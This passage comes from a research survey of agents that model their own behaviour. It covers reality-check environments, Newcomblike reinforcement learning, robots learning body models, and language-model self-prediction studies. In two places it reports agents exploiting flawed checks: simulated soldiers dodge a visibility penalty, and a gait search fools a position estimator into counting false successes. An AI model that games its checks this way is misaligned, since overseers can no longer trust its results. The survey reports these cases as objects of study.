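The improvement comes from making the agent's hypothetical behaviour simpler. In the version with zeroed rewards, the altered history eventually contains an action that the agent would not have taken without its rewards. From then on, the copy repeats its first action, so the test only requires the agent to use the colour it used first, which any competent learner can pick up. The check is a form of self-simulation, but the agent does not use it to predict what the copy will do.

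### What the average score measures

An agent that always takes the same action needs no self-model, but it gets a perfect score in several of these environments. It acts as it would have if its rewards had been zero or its history had been reversed. If its one action isn't "push", it also earns the full +0.5 in Tempting Button. Combining the tests with CartPole does not prevent this, since an agent can learn to balance the pole while always using the red joystick.

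A learner could also master Tempting Button by trying out whole policies. It could push every button for 1,000 rooms, push none for the next 1,000, and keep whichever policy had earned more. This would find the right policy without representing what the learner would do in a room it was not in. The 2021 set of 25 environments is broader still. One environment rewards fast responses and another rewards deterministic ones, and an agent can have either property without representing that it does.

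Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the reality check may not raise an agent's score on the full measure. The result depends on the programming language used to define K, because the language determines which environments count as simple. One could also devise environments that punish agents for freezing in impossible situations, although these seem contrived.

A high average is therefore weak evidence of self-reflection. A low average is more informative, at least for a learner that does well in ordinary environments, because it suggests that the learner ignores its hypothetical behaviour where that behaviour matters. The true-or-false environment tests self-prediction most directly, but even there a learner could memorise which answers earn rewards, as could anyone with the same record.

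### Giving the learner its own hypothetical action

*Pseudo-visibility* (Alexander and Pedersen, 2021) proposes the more direct remedy of computing the hypothetical action and showing it to the learner. It considers a video game whose computer-controlled characters learn to ignore a player they can see. During training, the environment computes what a character would have done if the player had been erased from its view, and penalizes the character if it did something else.

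The character can still react when it has enough reason to. If a guard loses 2 points for reacting and 10 for losing a treasure, it should react once doing so has more than a 20% chance of preventing a theft. Alexander and Pedersen also imagine a group of soldiers who find a loophole: one points at the player and takes the penalty, and the others open fire without a penalty, because they would have fired at the spot their comrade was pointing to even if it had looked empty.

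Alexander and Pedersen expected existing learners to do badly at this, for the same reason as in Tempting Button. They propose a wrapper around the learner. Whenever the player is in view, the wrapper erases the player from the image, runs the learner's own policy on the edited image, and attaches the resulting action to the real observation. The learner can then see what it would have done, and can learn that departing from that action lowers its reward. This takes only one extra run of the policy per step. They argue informally that the wrapper should help, but report no experiment. The wrapper also needs a programmer who already knows which counterfactual question matters.

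### When rewards depend on the policy

An environment can respond to an agent's policy without running a copy of it. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a driverless car that drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so they behave the same on both, and the careful days turn out better. But if a whole fleet always drives carefully, people learn that they can cut in front of it. Comparing the days correctly shows that careful driving is better on a single day, but wrongly suggests that always driving carefully is the better policy.

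Bell and colleagues model such cases as *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which the next state and the reward can depend on both the agent's action and its policy, including the probabilities the policy assigned to actions the agent did not take. Extended environments are more general because they can also depend on how the agent would act after a different history or different training.

The paper studies *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring, its policy settles down, and its estimates then become accurate, the final policy must be *ratifiable*. This means that every action it takes is the best one available, given that the environment is responding to that policy.

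Their version of Newcomb's problem shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing 5. A predictor knows the agent's probability p of taking only the closed box, and puts 10 in the closed box with probability p.

| p | Value of taking one box (10p) | Value of taking both (5 + 10p) | Average reward of the policy (5 + 5p) |
|---|---|---|---|
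| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. A learner that starts at p = 0.5 therefore moves towards taking both, and the closed box is empty more and more often. It ends at p = 0, the only ratifiable policy, with an average of 5, half of what it could have had. Its final estimates are all correct, since an agent that always takes both boxes would get nothing if it took only the closed one once. But the learner estimated only the effect of changing its action under the same policy, when it needed to estimate the effect of changing the policy itself.

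Ratifiable policies can be good. For example, two copies of a learner might play a game in which each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, and a learner could settle on either.

A learner may also never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, which resembles the coin-matching game against Omega, a traveller wants to avoid Death, who goes to each of two cities with the same probability as the traveller does. The only ratifiable policy is again an even split, and a learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate cannot settle on it. Bell and colleagues also simulated a learner playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each move with the same probability as the learner did. A win scored 1 and a loss scored −10. The learner kept switching its favourite move,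 in cycles that grew longer over time.

As a remedy, Bell and colleagues mention learning the value of whole policies. Earlier work they cite shows that such learners converge to the best policy among those they consider. In the boxes game, such a learner could try a few values of p, find that its average reward rises with p, and settle on p = 1. But the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of situations, as it did for the structural agent. Bell and colleagues mention neural networks that predict a policy's value from its description, but leave open how practical these networks are.

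### Recovering a world model from a policy

A learner can have a policy without any usable knowledge of it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent's policy about hypothetical goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves.

The agent takes a goal and its own history as input and returns an action. It can observe the environment's current state, and the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

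Suppose that a questioner wants to know the probability P that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a number of trials m and a threshold k. A trial means going to s and taking action a there.
2. Give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can start with action a and then reach s′ in at most k of the m trials, or start with a different action b and then reach s′ in more than k of them.
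3. Record only the agent's first action, which reveals which outcome it is pursuing.
4. Raise k until the agent switches from b to a. If it switches at k*, estimate P as (k* − ½) ÷ m.

If P = 0.3 and there are 10 trials, the chance of reaching s′ at most twice is 38%, and at most three times is 65%. An optimal agent therefore switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 trials, the estimate would be 0.295. An agent that is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as an optimal one could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate from 10 trials could be 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

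In general, the policy determines an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. An unreliable agent therefore still reveals an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception, because an error of 0.007 is larger than many probabilities that matter. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals it must achieve in the next step, its policy places no limits on P.

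An experiment tested a simplified version of the algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals built from up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the experiment tested only agents that planned with an explicit learned model, so it shows that the algorithm can recover a model already known to be there.

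*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that cannot observe the state directly, provided that δ is below one half. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. In Cifuentes's proof, an optimal agent can ignore its observations after choosing its first action, so its answers carry no information about the sensing map. An agent that overrated its hearing, like the one in the tiger problem, would not discover its mistake from these answers.

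### Could the agent question itself?

The questions in this theorem come from outside the agent. Richens and colleagues point out that they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model or knows what it contains. For the agent to extract the model on its own, several other conditions would have to hold.

To ask what it would do under a different goal, a learner would need to run its policy on that goal without acting on the result. The four learners in Tempting Button could not do this, because their policies do not take a goal as input. A hypothetical run would also have to leave the policy unchanged. Alexander and Pedersen warn that even a shared random-number generator can violate this condition, since each hypothetical call changes the numbers that the next real decision will use.

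The agent would also need enough computation. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 100 trials and an efficient search for the switching point, each transition takes about seven queries, so all of them together take about 14,000. The size of the goals is a bigger problem, because an either-or goal for 100 trials lists 2¹⁰⁰ sequences when written out in full. The policy would therefore have to accept a compressed description. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two sequences are enough for deterministic agents.

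Most importantly, the agent would need independent evidence that it is competent. Without that evidence, it would learn from its answers only what it would do. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world, the same algorithm returns that model, whether or not it is right. An agent with false beliefs would therefore get those beliefs back, and the guarantee would be only that the result was close to what it already believed. The agent would also have no privileged access, because anyone with a copy of the policy could run the same queries.

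If all of these conditions held, the agent could use the recovered model to predict the results of a different policy, which the value-based learners could not do. But the theorem assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. In a Newcomblike environment, the next state also depends on the policy, so an agent that planned with such a model would still take both boxes.

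## Robots that learn models of their own bodies

Unlike the learners that pushed every button, some robots learn a model of themselves by moving and observing the results. They usually model their bodies rather than their policies. A robot needs a model of its body to predict the effect of any motor command it has not sent, because that effect depends on the body.

Engineers normally write a robot's body model by hand. The model becomes inaccurate when a joint wears, a leg breaks or someone fits a new gripper. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, notes that a robot cannot observe its body from outside as it observes its surroundings, so its controller may keep using an outdated model.

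### Choosing the most informative movement

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its main body. Its software assumed eight limb segments but did not specify how they were connected. The robot learned this in a cycle:

1. It makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
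2. A search program produces 15 candidate body models, each a small physics simulation, that fit the readings so far.
3. The program tries out possible movements in every candidate and picks the one on which their predictions disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program revises the candidates to fit the new reading as well.

Suppose three candidate models predict that raising a front leg would tilt the body by 4, 5 and 4 degrees, and that pushing with a back leg would tilt it by 2, 15 and −8 degrees. Raising the front leg would reveal little, because the measured tilt would be about the same whichever model was right. Pushing with the back leg would count against at least two of them. The robot therefore pushes with the back leg to gain information, as the tiger agent does when it listens.

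After 16 movements, the program used the best candidate to search for a sequence of commands that made the simulated body move forwards. When the robot carried out that sequence, it also moved forwards, but by a different distance from the one predicted, probably because friction is hard to simulate.

Bongard and colleagues ran the process 30 times and compared it with two versions that made the same number of random movements. Choosing the movements led to a model with correctly connected limbs in 13 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for the random versions. That difference could be due to chance, but the average error of the final models was clearly lower, at 7.3 cm compared with 9.6 and 9.7 cm.

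The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot started from its best model of the intact body and adjusted only the lengths of the limbs. Its estimate of the damaged leg's length was off by an average of 2.2 cm with chosen movements, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm with random ones. The robot used the revised model to plan a new gait and moved forwards again.

Each run took 16 physical movements and more than 250,000 simulations. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots might have needed hundreds of thousands of physical trials to recover, during which a planetary rover could damage itself further or fall off a cliff. In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025), the damaged robot walks with its ordinary gait instead of making special test movements, and an algorithm compares its motion-sensor readings with simulations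 of various kinds of leg damage. This is safer, but the algorithm can only identify damage that it has simulated.

### Learning the effects of commands

The 2006 robot's candidate models had the laws of physics built in. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson used a neural network instead (Evarts, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, Columbia University, 2019). A robot arm with four joints moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the arm to within about 4 cm.

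The arm then used the network to plan how to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It always succeeded when it could correct its position between steps, but it succeeded only 44% of the time when it carried out the whole plan without feedback. The researchers then replaced one of the arm's parts with a deformed version. The robot detected the change, retrained its self-model and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

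A self-model network that predicts the next state from the current state and a command can also be used to evaluate a whole policy. In *On the Origins of Self-Modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) gave a policy a starting state and passed the action it chose to the self-model. The self-model predicted the next state, the policy chose an action for that state, and so on. The policy could therefore learn to walk from the self-model's predictions. They then used the same self-model to train a jumping policy, with no new data about the body.

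Across six simulated robots, the advantage of using a learned self-model over a policy trained directly on the same amount of data grew with the number of joints. With 1,000 recorded states, the number of joints accounted for 90% of the variation in that advantage. Six robots are a small sample, and 1,000 states are very few for the directly trained policy, which the researchers elsewhere trained on up to a million. They also report a 3,000% improvement on a physical robot with 12 joints, but the robot they compared it with never walked forwards.

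### Postures the robot has not taken

To avoid obstacles, a robot has to predict where its whole body would be, not only its hand. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict how far a given point in space would be from the surface of the robot's body if the joints were at given angles. A distance of zero means that the body would touch the point.

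Five depth cameras recorded a physical arm in 7,888 random postures, which took about 8 seconds each, or 17.5 hours. Training the model took about another day. The model was accurate to about 1% of the size of the workspace. To plan a path, the software queries the model about points on the obstacle for each posture the arm would pass through. In a simulated test with 100 targets, the planner found a path it predicted to be safe for 95, and 92 of those paths avoided the obstacle.

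The same network can diagnose damage. Chen and colleagues disconnected a motor so that one joint stayed at 90 degrees. The software used a single three-dimensional scan to search for the joint angles that best explained the arm's shape. It kept finding about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command, so it could identify the broken motor. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands but the shape did not, which pointed to a change in the body. Retraining the network on 50 new observations took about 8 minutes.

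Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. They trained and validated a network on 10,000 small video frames and tested it on another 2,000. The network predicts the arm's silhouette from its joint angles, and could therefore predict what the camera would show in postures the arm had not taken. A physical arm used it to trace a spiral and move around obstacles. Retraining restored the model's accuracy after a link was bent.

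Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur, noise and cluttered backgrounds considerably degraded existing visual self-models. Removing the noise and separating the robot from the background brought performance almost back to normal.

Even in a clear image, a robot must identify which body is its own before it can learn a model of it. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid appears on camera alongside people and other robots. It compares readings from its joint and position sensors with the camera images and selects the body that matches. It then learns a model of that body, which it can use to reach for targets, avoid collisions and imitate human movements.

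### A good picture can hide a bad model

A self-model can fit a robot's data well and still be wrong about how the robot moves. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. One had learned the axes from images, and the other from a few measured positions of the arm's tip. The two produced images of similar quality, but the average error in predicting the tip's position was 34.2 mm for the first and 2.5 mm for the second. With a black background instead of a white one, the model with the larger position error even had the better image score.

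Planning with the model did not expose the error either. With each model, the planner found joint angles that put the predicted tip within about 0.03 mm of the target. When the arm executed the commands, it missed by an average of 7.6 mm with the image-based axes and 2.3 mm with the measured ones. Like the tiger agent that overrates its hearing, the robot could not have found the error by checking its own calculations. The 2006 robot had a partial substitute for outside measurement, which was agreement among its candidate models. They tended to be more accurate when they agreed, but the correlation was only moderate (0.43).

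On a physical arm with six joints, Chen and Tan's self-model predicted the tip's position with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the standard model. In reaching tests, the self-model produced usable commands for 14 of 15 targets and the standard model for 12, but on the 12 targets that both could reach, the standard model had a smaller median error, at 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm.

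### Recovering without a diagnosis

A damaged robot may be able to recover without knowing what is broken. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013), a six-legged robot keeps its model of the intact body and learns where that model fails. The robot tries 25 gaits for three seconds each and compares the distance it covers with the model's prediction. From these tests, it learns to estimate the model's error for other gaits, based on when each foot touches the ground. It then looks for gaits that are fast in the model and that the model is likely to predict correctly, which in practice are gaits that do not depend on the broken part.

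The robot's usual gait covered 78 cm in three seconds before the damage and at most 26 cm afterwards. The new gaits covered 30 to 65 cm, depending on the damage, and took about 20 minutes to find. Koos and colleagues also tried their own version of the 2006 method, which took about 250 minutes per run and found no working gait for any of the three kinds of damage they tested. Some of its body models were wrong, and gaits that worked in the models often failed on the robot. Koos and colleagues designed the competing method and did only five runs per condition, but the 2006 method also did badly on the undamaged robot. This robot had 18 motors and was harder to model than the original, which had eight.

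In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) did most of the search for gaits before the robot was damaged. They simulated millions of gaits for an intact six-legged robot and stored about 13,000 good ones in a map, grouped by how much each leg touches the ground. A damaged robot tries the most promising gait, measures its speed, and adjusts its predictions for that gait and similar ones. It repeats this until a gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed it currently predicts for any gait.

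In the four conditions with structural damage, the robot typically needed 8 trials and about a minute. Its speed rose from 0.04 to 0.21 metres per second with one leg missing, and from 0.05 to 0.17 with two missing.

| Approach | Needed from the damaged robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revise a simulated body (2006) | 16 movements | A new body model, and a gait planned in it |
| Retrain a visual self-model (2021) | 50 observations | A new body model for planning any reach |
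| Learn where the old model fails (2013) | 25 trials | A gait |
| Search a prepared map of gaits (2014) | About 8 trials | A gait |

The two faster methods still depend on a body model, since both start from a simulation of the intact robot, but they don't update it. Cully and colleagues' map is also a form of counterfactual self-knowledge. Each entry is a prediction of how fast the robot would walk with a particular gait, which is the value of a whole policy. The learner in the game with two boxes lacked estimates of this kind.

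A robot that only has to keep walking therefore often doesn't need to update its body model. Updating is worthwhile when the robot has many different tasks, because it can use one model for all of them, or when an engineer needs to know which part to repair. It also helps when the damage is severe. In Koos and colleagues' experiment, losing a hind leg made the robot tip over in about half of its trials, and their method then did not perform statistically significantly better than a simple local search. They suggest updating the self-model in such cases. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) describes the same trade-off between self-modelling, which takes more data but can handle very large changes, and adapting the controller directly, which often relies on the damaged robot still resembling the earlier simulation.

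### The missing controller and state estimator

These body models all predict what would follow from a command or a posture, but not which command the robot's controller would choose. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not need a separate model of the policy, because they could run the policy itself on each imagined state. This self-simulation works as long as the robot can run its controller without moving. Evarts reported in 2019 that Kwiatkowski and Lipson were starting to explore whether robots could model their own minds as well as their bodies.

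The models also usually use the robot's estimate of its own state without checking it. If a joint sensor slipped by ten degrees, Chen and colleagues' network would give accurate answers about the wrong posture. Koos and colleagues had a similar problem with the software that estimated their robot's position from camera images. A simple trial-and-error search found gaits that made the software greatly overestimate how far the robot had walked, and the search counted these gaits as successes. Their own method avoided such gaits because the estimated distance did not match the body model's prediction. The body model thus served as a check on the state estimator, although the robot had no model of how the estimator worked.

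A robot from the Technical University of Munich evaluates its controller more directly. *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (Technische Universität München, 2026) describes a neural network that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, and also assesses whether it can perform the task. If it is unsure, the robot stops and waits for a person to guide it through the movement. Retraining on these situations reduced the amount of training needed by up to 20%. The robot's self-knowledge about its policy is coarse, because it estimates whether it can cope with a situation but does not predict what it would do if it carried on.

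## Language models predicting their answers to hypothetical prompts

A robot can find out what its controller would do in an imagined state by running the controller without moving. A language model can do the same with its policy even more easily, since its only actions are text. If someone asks how it would answer a question, it can write an answer and check. To test whether a model has any information about its policy beyond what this provides, researchers ask about the answer without letting the model write anything first.

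Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model's state is the text so far, and its policy gives a probability for each possible next token. The state-estimation function only adds each new token to the end of the text. The model produces each token in one *forward pass*, a run of the text through the layers of the network.

### Training a model to predict itself

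In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their answers to hypothetical prompts. For example, one prompt asks the model to complete "Near the summits of Mount". The hypothetical question quotes this prompt and asks only for the second character of the completion. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Other questions ask whether the answer would start with a vowel, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers determined the correct replies by giving the model each original prompt in a separate conversation.

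They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on about 30,000 of these questions and their correct replies. The training prompts came from six sets, including sequences of countries and sentences from Wikipedia. The test covered the same properties but used prompts from six other sets, including sequences of animals and exam questions.

A second model trained on the same facts about the first. If the first model knew only what the examples contained, the second should have predicted it about equally well. It did much worse:

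| Model predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) |

A fourth model, GPT-3.5, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points. All four are old models now.

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted themselves better than the other did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the result. More data did not close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The wording of the questions may also have handicapped models predicting another model, because it used "you" for facts about that other model. The 2025 version of *Looking Inward* changed "you" to "another model", which raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%.

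Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 32.6% accuracy, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. Some of the improvement after training probably does not reflect self-knowledge, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions or replied in the wrong format, and Binder and colleagues counted these replies as errors. This does not affect the comparison between two trained models, since both nearly always answered in the required format.

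The training examples contained only each model's most probable answer, yet the models also learned roughly how probable their other answers were. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should predict "a" as the second character with a probability of 70%. On a task of this kind, Llama's predicted probabilities differed from the actual ones by an average of 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after. Another model, trained to predict Llama's answers, was off by an average of 21.3 points. For some other properties, such as ethical choices, Llama had no clear advantage over the other model.

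Binder and colleagues also changed the behaviour of a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own answers. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the training data. On new prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. The difference was largest for ethical choices, where the figures were 76% and 24%. The model was therefore not just repeating memorised facts about its old answers. When the researchers used more than 1,000 answers, the model began to lose its ability to predict itself.

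The models failed to predict their own long answers. They did no better than guessing the most common reply when asked whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, what they would call the main character of a story, or how long a response would be. In other cases, models predicted their own behaviour successfully, but no better than another model could. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o learned to predict this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

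Training in self-prediction also barely improved other kinds of self-knowledge. GPT-4o's score went from 0.47 to 0.48 on a broad test of what models know about themselves and their situation. Copies of the model remained poor at choosing the same answer without communicating, which is similar to what an updateless agent must do in the game with two numbered rooms.

### What one forward pass would have to compute

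Binder and colleagues ruled out written reasoning because it would make the task too easy. A model that first writes "Lion" can simply copy the second letter, "i". Without written reasoning, the network has to work out the answer in its earlier layers and extract the property from it in its later layers, all in a single forward pass. Binder and colleagues suggest that the trained models do this, which would be a form of self-simulation, but they did not look inside the networks to check. The calibration results fit the idea, because a network that computes its usual probabilities for "cat", "bear" and "bat" has what it needs to find the probability that the second letter is "a".

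Self-simulation would also explain the failures. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in one pass. When it writes a long answer, it gets at least one pass for every word, and each pass can use the words already written. To predict the tenth word by self-simulation, it would have to work out the first nine in the same pass, and GPT-4o already struggled to predict the third.

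Predicting a film review does not require simulation, however. A person who dislikes horror films can predict that they would give one a bad review without composing the review. A model with general knowledge of its own tastes could do the same in one pass. The failure therefore suggests that these models lacked such knowledge or could not use it.

### Is a hypothetical only a rephrased question?

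Sceptics doubt that the experiment involves self-knowledge. During fine-tuning, a model could learn to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and treat the question as "What is the second letter of the name that completes this sentence?" Answering that takes two steps, neither of which refers to the model. Language models can answer similar two-step questions about the world, such as who the mother of the 42nd US president was, without first writing "Bill Clinton". A model would then predict itself better than other models do only because it answers two versions of a question alike. Linear regressions aren't introspective, but one fitted to half of a data set will usually resemble one fitted to the other half more than it resembles a different kind of model.

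Binder and colleagues' description of self-simulation is hard to distinguish from this account, since in both the network computes its ordinary answer and then a property of that answer. In their favour, the result can still give the user information about the model's policy, as when a model correctly reports that it would choose to charge customers for software updates. People also learn about their own values by imagining what they would do in a moral dilemma.

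As sceptics argue, a language model does not need a representation of itself to predict its answers to hypothetical prompts. Simulating its own answers would not show why it gives them, or what would happen if it had a different policy.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, define introspection as the ability to compute a function of one's own policy. If π is the policy, s is the text so far and f is some property, a model is *f-introspective* when it can directly and accurately compute

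f(π, s)

The second word of the model's answer to s is one example of f. The definition excludes written reasoning, which would let the model run π openly. Naphade and colleagues distinguish three forms:

- short-term: f(π, s) = E[g(s, a₁, …, a_K)]
- long-term: f(π, s) = lim E[g_K(s, a₁, …, a_K)] as K grows without limit
- inverse: f(π, s) = argmax π(τ | z, s), over all candidate inputs z

In the first two, a₁ to a_K are the next K tokens, and g measures some feature of them, such as how offensive they are. E averages over everything the policy might write. In practice, "without limit" means some large K. In the inverse form, a finished text τ is given, and the unknown is the input that would have made the policy most likely to produce it.

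Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks with about 200 items each. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not fine-tune the models they compared.

*K-th word* asks for a particular word of the answer the model would give, such as the third. This tests the short-term form.

*Ethical dilemmas* test the long-term form. The model first reasons in writing about a choice between A and B ten times, which gives an average probability p for each option. In separate runs without reasoning, it either predicts what it would conclude after reasoning (p′) or gives its immediate verdict (p\*). If p′ is closer to p than p\* is, the prediction appears to contain information about the model's reasoned conclusion that its immediate verdict does not. A program generated 750 dilemmas, and the researchers kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most.

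*Prompt reconstruction* gives the model one of its own answers and several versions of a question, and asks which version led to it.

In *Heads-Up*, the model writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy has to guess the word.

Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if there were no real advantage.

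The margins seem small. The published scores include rows for ten models and a row labelled "Self Introspection". If that row is the average of the models' results on themselves, and each other row is one model's average as a predictor, self-prediction was ahead by about 2 points on K-th words and 6 on dilemmas. It was behind by 4 on prompt reconstruction and 1 on Heads-Up, and ahead by less than 1 overall. All the models scored above 90% on Heads-Up, so that task hardly separates them.

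Inconsistent task descriptions also make the scores hard to interpret. Naphade and colleagues describe five candidate questions in prompt reconstruction, but the prompt they print lists three. Guessing would score 20% with five candidates and 33% with three, and the ten models scored between 36% and 61%. They also give the range of K as both 1 to 10 and 1 to 3, which affects the difficulty because an opening word such as "The" is much easier to guess than a tenth word.

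A more serious problem is that the outsiders had no information about the model they were predicting, whereas those in Binder and colleagues' experiment had up to 30,000 examples. Without such information, an outsider could do little better than give its own answer, so a model would beat it just by being consistent with itself.

The dilemmas avoid part of this problem, because they compare a model's prediction with its own first reaction. In GPT-5.2, the prediction was much closer to the considered view. But the measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, heavily penalises confident errors, so a cautious guess can do well without any self-knowledge. Suppose that a model favours A with a probability of 60% after reasoning, and its first reaction is 95%. The distance is then

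0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.56

If the model had instead predicted 50% for every dilemma, the distance would be only 0.02. Comparing its actual predictions with this constant guess would show whether GPT-5.2 could predict which way it would lean or had merely become less confident.

Naphade and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. They measured how strongly the network favoured A or B after each layer, and found that the prediction and the first reaction diverged at layer 60. At that layer, the network's *attention*, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token, was more evenly spread when the model was predicting its considered view. Copying that attention pattern into the first-reaction run produced 23.9% of the shift between the two verdicts.

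This is causal evidence that attention contributes to the shift, but about three quarters of the shift must have other causes. The two runs also had different prompts. One prompt mentions step-by-step reasoning and instructs the model to consider its "specific biases and tendencies", which might spread attention more widely even if the model had no access to its later conclusions.

Another experiment shows how ordinary training could produce self-prediction. Naphade and colleagues trained a small model to begin its answers to 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at naming those words when asked what its first or second word would be, although it had never been trained to make such predictions. It may only have learned to associate each word with its prompt and produced the word however the researchers asked, as the sceptics' account of fine-tuning would predict.

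### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this alone could make it better at predicting its own answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for this similarity. They studied 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including pairs that differed only in their random initialization.

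They measured what each model knows about grammar in two ways. The direct method takes two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", and compares the probabilities that the model gives them:

ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other method is to ask the model which sentence is better English and compare the probabilities of its two possible replies. This gives a second number, ΔMeta. If a model can access its own knowledge of language, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect more closely than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model.

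On the 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed, the correlation between the preferences in the models' replies (ΔMeta) and those in their probabilities (ΔDirect) never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. The correlation was higher between similar models than between dissimilar ones, but a model's replies matched the probabilities of its near-twin about as well as its own. The result was the same when the models chose between two ways to continue a text, whether the text was from Wikipedia, recent news or random sequences of words. The models were generally good at judging grammar by either method, so they had understood the questions.

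Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity in this way. They acknowledge two limits of their own test. They did not train any model to predict itself, and they could not include closed commercial models because the direct method needs access to a model's probabilities.

A model could be simulating itself even if it predicted a near-twin's answers exactly as well as its own. If two models behave almost identically, each can predict the other by simulating itself, just as a person might predict an identical twin's choice by imagining their own. The model's knowledge would then apply to any model of that kind. The low correlation within each model is stronger evidence against self-knowledge, since it suggests that the models use different knowledge to answer questions about sentences than to write them.

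*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which mainly tests whether models notice concepts that researchers inject into their processing, proposes a way to reconcile the findings. It suggests that models predict themselves better than other models do because each has access to the abstractions it learned, but that this does not require awareness of their own processing.

Two other papers support the view that a model contains some information about itself that other models lack. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that, where models disagreed on factual questions, a model's own internal representations predicted whether its answer was correct better than another model's did. It found no such advantage for mathematics. The advantage on factual questions grew from the early and middle layers onwards, which would fit a process of recalling facts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*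 (2026) found that a model's explanations of its behaviour helped observers predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger.

### Outsiders with the same amount of computation

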